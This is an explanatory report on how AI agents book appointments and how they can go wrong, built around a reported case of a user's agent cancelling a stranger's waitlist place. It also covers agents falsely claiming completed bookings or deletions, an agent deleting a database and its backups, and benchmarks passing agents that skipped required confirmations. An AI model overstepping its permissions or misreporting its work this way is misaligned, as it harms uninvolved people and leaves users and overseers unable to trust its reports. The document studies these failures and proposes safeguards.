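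The software permitted the removal, and Andrew's question came close to requesting something like it. But he tried to reverse it, which suggests that he didn't endorse it, and the stranger hadn't agreed to it.

Accounts differ on whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Andrew asked about the waitlist. The Next Web reports that the removal came first, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* both place it after his question. The agent's message, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", fits either version, because the agent could have run its test between the question and the reply.

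The story also depends on one user and his messages. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and this led to considerable public doubt about his account, according to Information Age. He has since deleted a blog post about the episode and declined an interview with the BBC, and the company behind the booking software wouldn't discuss the episode. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published a response the day after the ABC report. That response (ASD, 2026) relies on the report for its facts, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The case is plausible but unproven. It can help identify what could go wrong, but it is less useful for estimating how often such failures happen.

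### Bad software, a bad request or a bad agent?

Commentators have blamed the booking software, the user and the agent, and each explanation covers a different part of the story.

According to The Next Web, Graham Barlow of the website TechRadar said the gym's system should never have been so easy to break. A single check on who holds a place would have protected the stranger from any agent or person who found the flaw. The flaw explains why the cancellation worked and why the agent couldn't reverse it, but we still need to explain why the agent tried it at all.

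The security researcher Florian Roth pointed out that Andrew had asked whether the agent could put him first when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. This explains why the agent was looking at the waitlist only if Andrew asked before the removal. Even then, he had only asked whether the agent could move him up, and it could have answered no.

The website Engadget took Andrew's side, asking whether he should have had to request a gym class without any hacking. He could hardly have listed every method he didn't want, just as no clinic can list every obstacle to an appointment, but a general instruction can rule out many of them. Barlow now ends every prompt to an agent by telling it to use only options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. Adding this takes a few seconds and would have ruled out removing the stranger, provided the agent obeyed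 it. The voice assistants in *CAR-bench* sometimes broke rules in their own instructions, which is a reason not to rely on a sentence in a prompt.

Others blame the agent. Axios argues that an AI trained to pursue a goal doesn't automatically acquire human judgment about acceptable means. On this view, the agent mistook access for permission and treated any call that succeeded as approved. Only this explanation accounts for the agent testing cancellation on a real person's booking. A software developer would have created a dummy booking and cancelled that instead.

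ASD calls this behavior specification gaming, meaning that it satisfies the wording of an objective in a way that conflicts with its purpose. The term fits the classes booked months ahead, since Andrew did want classes. It fits the waitlist less well, because he asked about first place and got third. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish exactly as worded. It says the agent got somebody into a full class by cancelling other people's reservations, which is an overstatement, since Andrew only reached third place on the waitlist. The waitlist case looks more like careless experimenting than a wish granted too literally, although the only evidence for that is the agent's own message, and agents' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable.

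The fault may also be specific to certain models. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top companies will usually reject such behavior, and that nobody had specified which version of Claude was involved. He has an interest in his program's reputation, but he also said the same thing could happen with any software that turns a model into an agent.

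Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio combined all three explanations, calling the user's goal the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorization the vulnerability. That description seems right, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about who should fix what. Repairing the gym's software protects everybody on that gym's lists from any agent. Improving an agent's judgment protects people on every site it visits, including sites with undiscovered flaws. A better prompt protects people only from that one user's agent, and only while the agent follows it.

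The law doesn't yet settle who is liable when an agent's unauthorized action causes harm. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that software can't be liable because it is not a legal person. He said liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the faulty system. He thinks much depends on what the user authorized and which risks people could reasonably anticipate, so whether the user asked a question or gave an instruction might matter in court.

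### What cancelling can and cannot undo

Andrew's instruction to undo the change came in the same conversation but was still too late. An action is reversible for an agent if the agent can later restore what the action changed. In the notation of the planning rules, if action a turns state s into state s′, the agent must be able to carry out some sequence of actions b₁, …, bₙ that leads from s′ back to s.

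Removing the stranger failed this test because no sequence of ordinary actions by anyone could restore the list to its old state. The software let the agent add only Andrew, and the stranger could rejoin only in last place instead of first. Before deleting the stranger's place, the agent could have checked whether it was able to restore it.

Booking and cancelling look like opposites, but they aren't equally easy to reverse. An agent that books a free slot by mistake can usually cancel it and leave things roughly as they were, unless there is a fee. An agent that cancels a slot by mistake can get it back only if nobody else has taken it. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each working hour that another patient takes Dr Osei's Thursday slot once it is free. The chance that it is still free after n hours is

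0.8ⁿ

That comes to 51% after three hours and 17% after eight. The mistake does little harm if the patient notices it at once, but the harm grows by the next day. An agent that moves an appointment should therefore secure the new slot before giving up the old one, wherever the clinic lets a patient briefly hold both.

Undoing a change in the data doesn't always undo its effects in the real world. Suppose the clinic puts a cancelled appointment back in the calendar after an hour. The calendar's log would show a fully corrected error, but the patient has meanwhile received a message that the visit is off and has agreed to work that morning. They may also have paid for a train ticket they can't return.

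People take precautions, such as keeping backups, so that they can undo mistakes, but an agent can destroy those precautions too. Raghavan and Schneier mention an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An agent that can delete a database shouldn't have access to its backups.

### Confirmation, holds and narrower tools

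Designers can make the user approve an action, make the action easier to reverse, or take it away from the agent.

With confirmation, the agent prepares an action, and the software carries it out only after the user approves. ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, particularly where other users may be involved. It also advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks and not giving them broad access.

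An agent that decides for itself when to ask will ask at the wrong times. When Andrew had his agent email the software provider about the flaw, it waited for his approval before sending the draft, though it had earlier removed a stranger from a waitlist without asking him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records a complaint by Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, that another assistant, Instinct, had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, but she said the incident broke her trust. That makes sense even if she would have approved every word, because she had learned that the assistant could write to anybody in her name without telling her. The software should therefore enforce a fixed list of steps that need approval.

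A user who has to approve a hundred actions a month may stop reading the requests. If the agent asks only before irreversible steps, perhaps five times a month, the user is more likely to make an actual decision. The wording of the request also matters. "Improve your waitlist position?" encourages approval, whereas "Cancel the place of the person in first position? I can't restore it afterward" would have given Andrew the facts he needed.

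Even when an agent asks a clear question, it asks only the user, who cannot consent for a stranger. Andrew would probably have refused, but a less scrupulous gym member might have agreed, so confirmation does much less to protect other people from users than to protect users from their agents.

A temporary hold reserves a slot for a short time without booking it, so the patient can decide. If the patient does nothing, the slot automatically becomes free again. The same idea works for cancellations. If the gym's software had held each cancelled place for ten minutes before moving everyone up, staff could have put the stranger back in first position.

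When an agent holds appointment slots for one patient, other patients can't book them. Suppose a clinic has 40 free slots next week, and ten agents each hold three of them for two hours while their patients decide. Someone who phones during those two hours will be told that only ten slots are free, although the ten patients will book at most ten and leave at least 30. Limiting each patient to one hold reduces this waste, but patients can then consider only one option at a time. Delaying a cancellation can also keep a place from someone else. A ten-minute delay hardly matters a week before a class, but half an hour before, it might leave a place empty that somebody wanted.

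The most dependable protection for strangers is to give the agent tools that work only on its own user's bookings. In PDDL, the rule for cancelling would be:

```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?u - user ?b - booking)
  :precondition (holds ?u ?b)
  :effect (not (holds ?u ?b)))
```

The precondition requires that user u holds booking b. The software must also identify u from the login, because an agent that can fill in any name could claim to act for the stranger.

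Either the provider's own software or a separate program between the agent and the provider can apply the rule. According to The Next Web, the startup Arcade raised $60 million in June 2026 to build a separate program that checks each request against the user's permissions. Its chief executive's principle is that whatever takes an action should never authorize it. But a separate program works only if the agent can't get around it. An agent that can browse the web or write its own code might reach the provider by another route, so the provider's own check is stronger.

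Narrow tools also block some legitimate work, such as a parent booking for a child, a carer cancelling for someone in hospital, or a receptionist moving a whole morning's patients when Dr Osei is ill. The clinic needs a record of who may act for whom, and somebody has to update it as children grow up and carers change.

These protections cover different mistakes:

| Protection | Removing a stranger from a waitlist | Booking Dr Lind unasked | Cancelling the user's own visit by mistake |
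|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | prevents it if the user refuses | prevents it if the user reads the message | prevents it if the user reads the message |
| Hold or delay | allows time to reverse it | allows time to reverse it | allows time to reverse it |
| Own bookings only | prevents it | no effect | no effect |

A clinic that restricted its agent to the patient's own bookings and stopped there would have protected everyone except the patient.

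### Whether to let patients' agents in

The clinic in the example runs its own agent and can choose the agent's tools. It has far less control over an agent that a patient brings, as Andrew did at his gym. Institutions are now deciding whether to allow such agents.

*The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of the hospital group Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. Zocdoc, by contrast, admits registered outside agents. Its chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, told Hughes that this was a "contrarian move", since much of the industry remains wary.

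A hospital could reasonably block agents. It built its scheduling system for people who use the buttons on the screen, and ASD warns providers that agents might find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. When an agent logs in with a patient's password, the hospital can't easily tell whether the patient approved a cancellation or even knows about it. If something goes wrong, the person harmed may be another patient, to whom the hospital has the same duty as to the agent's user.

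But a ban leaves the weakness in place. It could also be hard to enforce, because an agent that uses a patient's login may look much like the patient. The people most harmed would be those who struggle to spend half an hour on hold, and they might gain the most from an agent. A hospital that has registered an agent can limit its tools, count its errors and withdraw its access without locking out the patient. However, a large company can meet the registration requirements far more easily than a person running a free program at home.

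A hospital has the most control over an agent it builds itself, but that agent may not fully serve the patient's interests. The hospital wants to fill Dr Lind's empty slot, while a patient's agent would be more likely to wait for an appointment with Dr Osei. Neither agent is likely to protect the patient who already has the ten o'clock appointment, so the scheduling software has to do that whichever agent the hospital admits.

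Outside agents could also make it less fair to give free slots to whoever books first. Suppose Dr Osei's clinic gets five cancellations a day. Someone who phones each morning and afternoon will usually lose those slots to an agent that checks the calendar every minute. Each of the agent's bookings is permitted, its user requested and welcomes it, and nobody loses a slot they already had. But the other patients accepted the rule when everyone had to phone. The clinic could keep booking fair by offering cancelled slots to a waitlist in order, which would make constant checking pointless.

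### Counting side effects

A hospital choosing which AI agents to allow would like to know how often each one does something nobody authorized, but published counts are hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, logged 19 unauthorized actions across 122 test runs. That is about one for every six runs, but the total doesn't show whether the actions were spread across 19 runs or concentrated in a few. A rate from security tests also doesn't carry over to ordinary bookings.

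For a booking system, a natural method is to compare the record before and after the agent's work. Let D be the set of changes the agent caused and R the set of changes that somebody with the right to do so had authorized. The side effects are the changes in D that are not in R:

side effects = D \ R

The checking programs in *ASPERA* look for side effects of this kind in a simulated office.

The gym example shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of harm. When the agent removed the person in first position, three people moved up, including Andrew. Four people's places changed without proper authorization, but only the person removed lost anything. A better score would count the people who ended up worse off and include whether anyone could restore what they had lost. It would still miss effects outside the record, such as the removed person missing a class they had arranged childcare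 to attend.

Raghavan and Schneier propose the genie coefficient, which is meant to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. It would catch the Lind booking, which a count of damaged records would miss. But it compares the agent's actions only with what its own user meant. If a gym member sincerely wanted a stranger taken off the list and the agent did it, the agent would get a perfect score. A measure of acceptability needs a separate term for effects on other people.

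Any such score also depends on how often the agent could misbehave. Suppose one booking system in 200 lets users cancel other people's places. An agent that always exploits this flaw would do so in at most 0.5% of ordinary bookings. A more careful agent that exploits it one time in ten would score 10% in a test where every system had the flaw. The careful agent's score would be at least 20 times higher, even though it would cancel other people's places a tenth as often in ordinary use. A hospital comparing two agents should therefore test both with the same opportunities to misbehave.

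## Effective: whether the booking exists and the meeting happens

Suppose the patient chooses Thursday at ten and the agent reports that it has booked Dr Osei. The report, the entry in the clinic's calendar and the meeting can each occur without the others.

| What happened | Agent reports a booking | Record shows one | They meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the booking tool | yes | no | only if staff fit the patient in |
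| The booking went through but the reply got lost | no | yes | only if the patient finds out |
| The patient's car won't start | yes | yes | no |
| The patient walks in and Dr Osei has time | no | no | yes |

A calendar can be wrong about where Dr Osei is, but it can hardly be wrong about whether the patient has a booking, because making the entry creates the booking. The philosopher John Searle called such facts institutional. They exist because people accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money in a certain country, and a calendar entry counts as an appointment at the clinic. He contrasted them with brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, which don't depend on what anybody accepts.

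The entry also obliges the clinic to give the patient the slot. In *OutfitterBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated rental shop, breaking such an obligation costs money. One agent had accepted a booking for sleeping bags and pads. The day before pickup, it checked the cleaning queue, which showed that they would be ready a day late, but it didn't change its plan for them. The booking fell through, and the shop refunded the prepayment of 2.50 and paid another 10 in compensation for breaking its promise.

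An agent with accurate access to a clinic's calendar can normally tell whether a booking exists, although the booking depends only partly on the calendar entry. If the agent gave the patient a confirmation number and the entry then vanished, many clinics would still honor the appointment. A calendar entry doesn't make it true that the patient attended, so even a perfect calendar is only evidence about attendance.

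### Bookings that exist only in the agent's report

A fault in the code around the model can cause an agent to announce a booking it never made. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers that proprietary models gave without making a tool call. In 462 of 469 cases, the model had written a request for an action and its final answer in the same response. The program that read the response accepted the final answer and ended the run before carrying out the action, so the answer gave the expected result instead of a real one.

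Agents also make false reports after a tool fails. In a test described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning up a Gmail account. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found invented results mainly in runs where the agent had retried a failing call at most once. The most misleading faults returned a believable part of the data. For example, a calendar search might return only the morning's slots, which would look like a complete list.

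Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in 9,876 published runs of simulated customer service by eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with such a claim, which is about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These figures may include some accurate reports of the wrong action, because the label is based on a confident closing message and a failing grade. For example, an agent that booked Dr Lind and said so could get the label if the task called for Dr Osei.

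False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani warns that a single such domain can't show that checking caused the difference. Still, a clinic could easily let patients check their bookings by having the booking system, rather than the agent, send the confirmation.

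Asking another language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent succeeded works badly. When Advani allowed each method to flag 10% of runs for human review, the best judge found 13% of the false claims of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, and false claims contain such messages.

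### Reading the record back

Comparing the report with the calendar is more direct. Hippocratic AI, the company behind the phone agent Polaris, does this with what it calls an online verifier, a combination of fixed rules and language models that runs during the call:

1. The agent proposes or makes an appointment.
2. The verifier queries the scheduling system to confirm that the appointment exists there.
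3. If the appointment is missing or its details differ, the system corrects the error while the patient is still on the line.
4. After the call, other models check again, and staff phone the patient if they find a false booking.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that the verifier cut false bookings from 0.49% to 0.13% of audited scheduling interactions, and that the checks after the call caught the rest within minutes.

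This is rare evidence from real patients, but it comes from a company describing its own product. The paper says only that the audit covered "thousands" of interactions, and it doesn't say whether both rates come from the same calls. Elsewhere it reports appointment-booking error rates of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% for the full system, without explaining how these relate to the other two figures.

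The measure also covers only one kind of error, telling a patient about a booking that doesn't exist. An interaction counts as correct if the agent books Dr Lind and says so, because the report matches the calendar. If the agent books Dr Lind but tells the patient to expect Dr Osei, checking the details could catch the mismatch. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) grades phone agents for a simulated bank on whether what they tell the caller matches what the system shows.

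A false-booking rate also leaves out patients who never get a booking. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) describes a 71-year-old British woman who said she tried five times to get past her practice's AI receptionist after a stroke. The practice later dropped the tool.

### Three success rates that measure different things

CareConnect, the booking agent described at the start, completed 624 of its 680 test scenarios, or 91.8%. Its 8.2% failure rate and Polaris's 0.49% false-booking rate measure different things, so they don't show that Polaris is far more reliable. An agent that told every caller it couldn't help would have a false-booking rate of zero but would fail nearly all of CareConnect's booking scenarios.

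CareConnect's overall figure also includes 280 scenarios about giving information and handling emergencies or medical questions. It passed 360 (90%) of the other 400, which cover standard bookings, changes and difficult cases. Hasan and colleagues counted a scenario as complete if the agent made the right tool calls with the right inputs and gave an appropriate reply. The patients and doctors were synthetic, so the scenarios could not test whether people turn up to their appointments. Hasan and colleagues say that CareConnect outperforms human receptionists, but the 85% success rate for receptionists is an estimate from industry data, and no receptionist attempted the scenarios.

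A third measure is whether every reply fits the current data. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach for players of a Tencent video game. When a player asks which of their pets can beat an opponent, the coach might recommend one with a skill the player hasn't unlocked. To prevent this, a separate model call identifies what the player is asking for, ordinary code compares the request with what the player owns, and rules then limit what the reply may claim. Other parts of the system fetch live data sooner and keep track of earlier advice.

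Human annotators judged about 1,000 replies in 200 conversations. The share of replies that fit the player's situation rose from 69.8% for a standard planning agent to 96.7%, and the share of conversations with no bad replies rose from 26.5% to 83.5%. About one conversation in six still contained a bad reply, because a typical conversation had five replies.

A clinic could use the same design to stop its agent from offering a slot that has already been taken. But the design would be less reliable there than in a game, where the database determines what a player owns. Dr Osei may be absent even when the calendar shows an open slot.

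### When the slot goes while the patient decides

An agent can read the calendar correctly and still have outdated information a minute later. Suppose it sees that Dr Osei is free on Thursday at ten and offers a patient the slot. While the patient decides, another caller books it. If the patient then accepts and the software saves the agent's booking without checking that the slot is still free, it may overwrite the other caller's.

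Checking again just before booking leaves less time for the data to change, but it can still change before the booking is made. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a real database and scripted actions such as publishing a file or granting someone access. When they forced another program to make a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the database checked the condition and made the change in a single step. Because the test deliberately forced bad timing, real clashes would be much rarer, but a busy clinic would eventually have some.

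The write has to depend on the right condition. A common method gives each entry a version number and rejects a write if the number has changed since the agent read the entry. This stops unsafe writes, but it also blocked 80% of the harmless changes in the test. At a clinic, it might reject a booking because somebody had added a wheelchair-access note to the slot. A rule that checks only whether the slot is still free would let the booking through. In the test, such rules blocked no harmless changes, but they missed all five hazards that the researchers had left out of the conditions, as any rule with missing preconditions would.

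This protects the other caller, but the patient still loses a slot they had just chosen. A hold prevents that. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which publishes standards for medical software, includes an optional hold in its scheduling standard:

1. The agent's software asks for possible appointments.
2. It requests a hold on one of them. As IHE's *OperationDefinition appointment-hold* specifies, the server checks that the people and equipment are still available and accepts or rejects the hold.
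3. The patient decides or supplies missing information.
4. The software requests the booking, and under IHE's *Book_Appointment_Operation* (2024) the server checks availability once more.

An agent that needs the patient's approval should hold the slot before asking, because someone else could book it while the patient is reading the question. In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) enforced confirmation in a simulated shop by making the first call to a tool a rehearsal, which checks whether the action is allowed and prompts the agent to ask the customer. For an appointment, the rehearsal would also need to place the hold.

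Fresh data doesn't prevent every double booking. In *OutfitterBench*, an agent accepted an order for the shop's only long-lasting lantern. Four days later, it looked up that order and still accepted another for overlapping dates. It noticed the clash six days after that, two days before the first rental. The software should have refused the second order, since having the relevant information didn't stop the agent from accepting it.

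### Retries that book twice

Sometimes the agent sends a booking request and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may have gone through before the reply got lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent can't tell which is the case, so giving up could leave the patient without an appointment, and trying again could book a second one.

The software won't book the same slot twice, which gives some protection against duplicates, but its refusal can mislead the agent. Suppose the agent requests Dr Osei on Thursday at 10:00, gets no reply and tries again. The software replies that the slot is taken, because the first request succeeded. If the agent assumes another patient took the slot, it may book a second appointment on Tuesday at 15:00.

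Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose that the software around the agent look before it retries:

1. Send the request with an identifier.
2. If the reply is unclear, wait briefly and read the record.
3. If the record shows the intended result, report success.
4. If it shows that nothing has happened, send the request again with the same identifier.
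5. If the record is inconclusive, wait and read it again.

The check must cover the whole result, because the patient's Thursday appointment may be with the wrong doctor. The published procedure reports failure when it runs out of tries, even if the record is still inconclusive. A clinic's agent should instead tell the patient that it hasn't yet confirmed whether the booking exists, and pass the case to staff.

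Reading the record works only if the first request has already taken effect and is visible. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of reading can solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent always completes the booking within T minutes when the original request never arrived. To do that, it must send a second request within T minutes. Now suppose the original is merely slow and takes effect after δ minutes, and that new entries take λ minutes to show up. If

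δ > T + λ

then the agent sees exactly what it would have seen had the request never arrived. It therefore sends the second request, and both take effect.

Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows how slow a request can be. When delays varied widely, only 84% of Li's trials ended with the task completed and no duplicates, even with waits of up to an hour.

Engineers call this identifier an idempotency key. The server acts on each key at most once, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the original result. The slow request and the retry then produce only one booking, whichever arrives first. In the Thursday example, the server would respond to the second request with "booked" instead of "taken".

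Li tested both approaches in simulated services for things like billing, email and support tickets, most of which didn't accept identifiers. These are the shares of runs in which four recent models performed an action more than once:

| What went wrong | Services as built | Identifiers accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request was slow to take effect | 61% | 9% |
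| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Stronger models handle lost replies better. The six strongest of the nine models in the study almost always read the record before retrying, and they duplicated the action only 0.5% of the time. They did far worse on the other two faults, which reading the record can't resolve. Agents also made fewer duplicates when a service offered no way to read the record, because they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting an outdated list.

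The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the identifier off the first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The software that runs the agent should therefore create the identifier and keep it fixed. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs partly from the time of the request, rounded to an interval, so a retry in the next interval could get a new identifier and lose the protection against duplicates.

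An agent's own report is little help in finding duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Grading an agent by the final database

Since reports are unreliable, developers often grade agents on the record they leave behind. The best-known example is τ-bench, by researchers at Sierra. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve customers of a simulated shop and airline. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The grade is a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

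r = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the designers specified. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as a refund amount. This scoring works only if each task has one correct outcome, so the designers ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that allowed another.

They also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all k attempts. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has an estimated pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50% and a pass^4 of zero. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts.

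Leading models now routinely score above 80% on the shop and airline tasks and on a later telecom set, according to Sierra. The newer banking tasks are harder because the agent has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents. When Sierra introduced these tasks in *τ³-Bench*, the best model solved about 25% of them. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The older tasks are probably a better guide to booking a simple appointment, which doesn't require searching hundreds of documents for the rules.

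Would this kind of grade catch the Lind booking? That depends on what the designers told the simulated patient:

| Patient's hidden instructions | Correct final database | Booking Dr Lind unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Wants Dr Osei, and would take Thursday at ten instead | Dr Osei, Thursday 10:00 | fails |
| Wants Tuesday at ten, and would see anyone | Dr Lind, Tuesday 10:00 | passes |
| Will accept only Dr Osei on Tuesday at ten | no new booking | fails |

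In the middle case, the agent passes even though it guessed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks without asking for the confirmation the rules require. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results corrupt successes. According to Advani's summary of that work, 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench involved a procedural violation.

The last case has the opposite weakness, since an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the original airline tasks. Sierra has since revised many of the older tasks. A patient who would be equally happy with Dr Lind or with Thursday can't appear in the benchmark, because the task would have two correct outcomes.

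Designers can add checks on the conversation. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents that a March 2026 release of the benchmark has a language model check statements about the agent's behavior, but only 40 of the 114 shop tasks contain such statements. A clinic could write a statement for its own tests, such as "The agent asked before booking a different doctor." Checking that statement is a narrower task than judging whether the agent succeeded, so a model may do it more reliably.

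### From the booking to the meeting

All these grades are based only on the database, but a clinic can record who arrives and match the arrivals to the agent's bookings. That record can also be wrong, for instance if a receptionist forgets to check somebody in, but it at least describes the visit the patient wanted.

Measuring arrivals as well as bookings would probably change which problem looks largest. Suppose an agent tells 1,000 patients that they have an appointment, and 10% of those who do have one don't come. If Polaris's rates applied to these reports, about five patients would have no booking if the agent worked without the verifier, and about one if it worked with it. Roughly 100 would miss a real appointment. A false booking does more harm to the patient, who may make a wasted trip, but even a perfect verifier wouldn't prevent the missed visits.

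To reduce missed appointments, an agent can ask about transport, send a reminder, and make it easy to cancel in time for someone else to use the slot. The clinic could also compare attendance at substitute bookings with attendance at the ones patients asked for. If patients the agent booked with Dr Lind without asking miss their appointments more often, the substitutions are a likely cause, and the clinic can phone a few of those patients to check.
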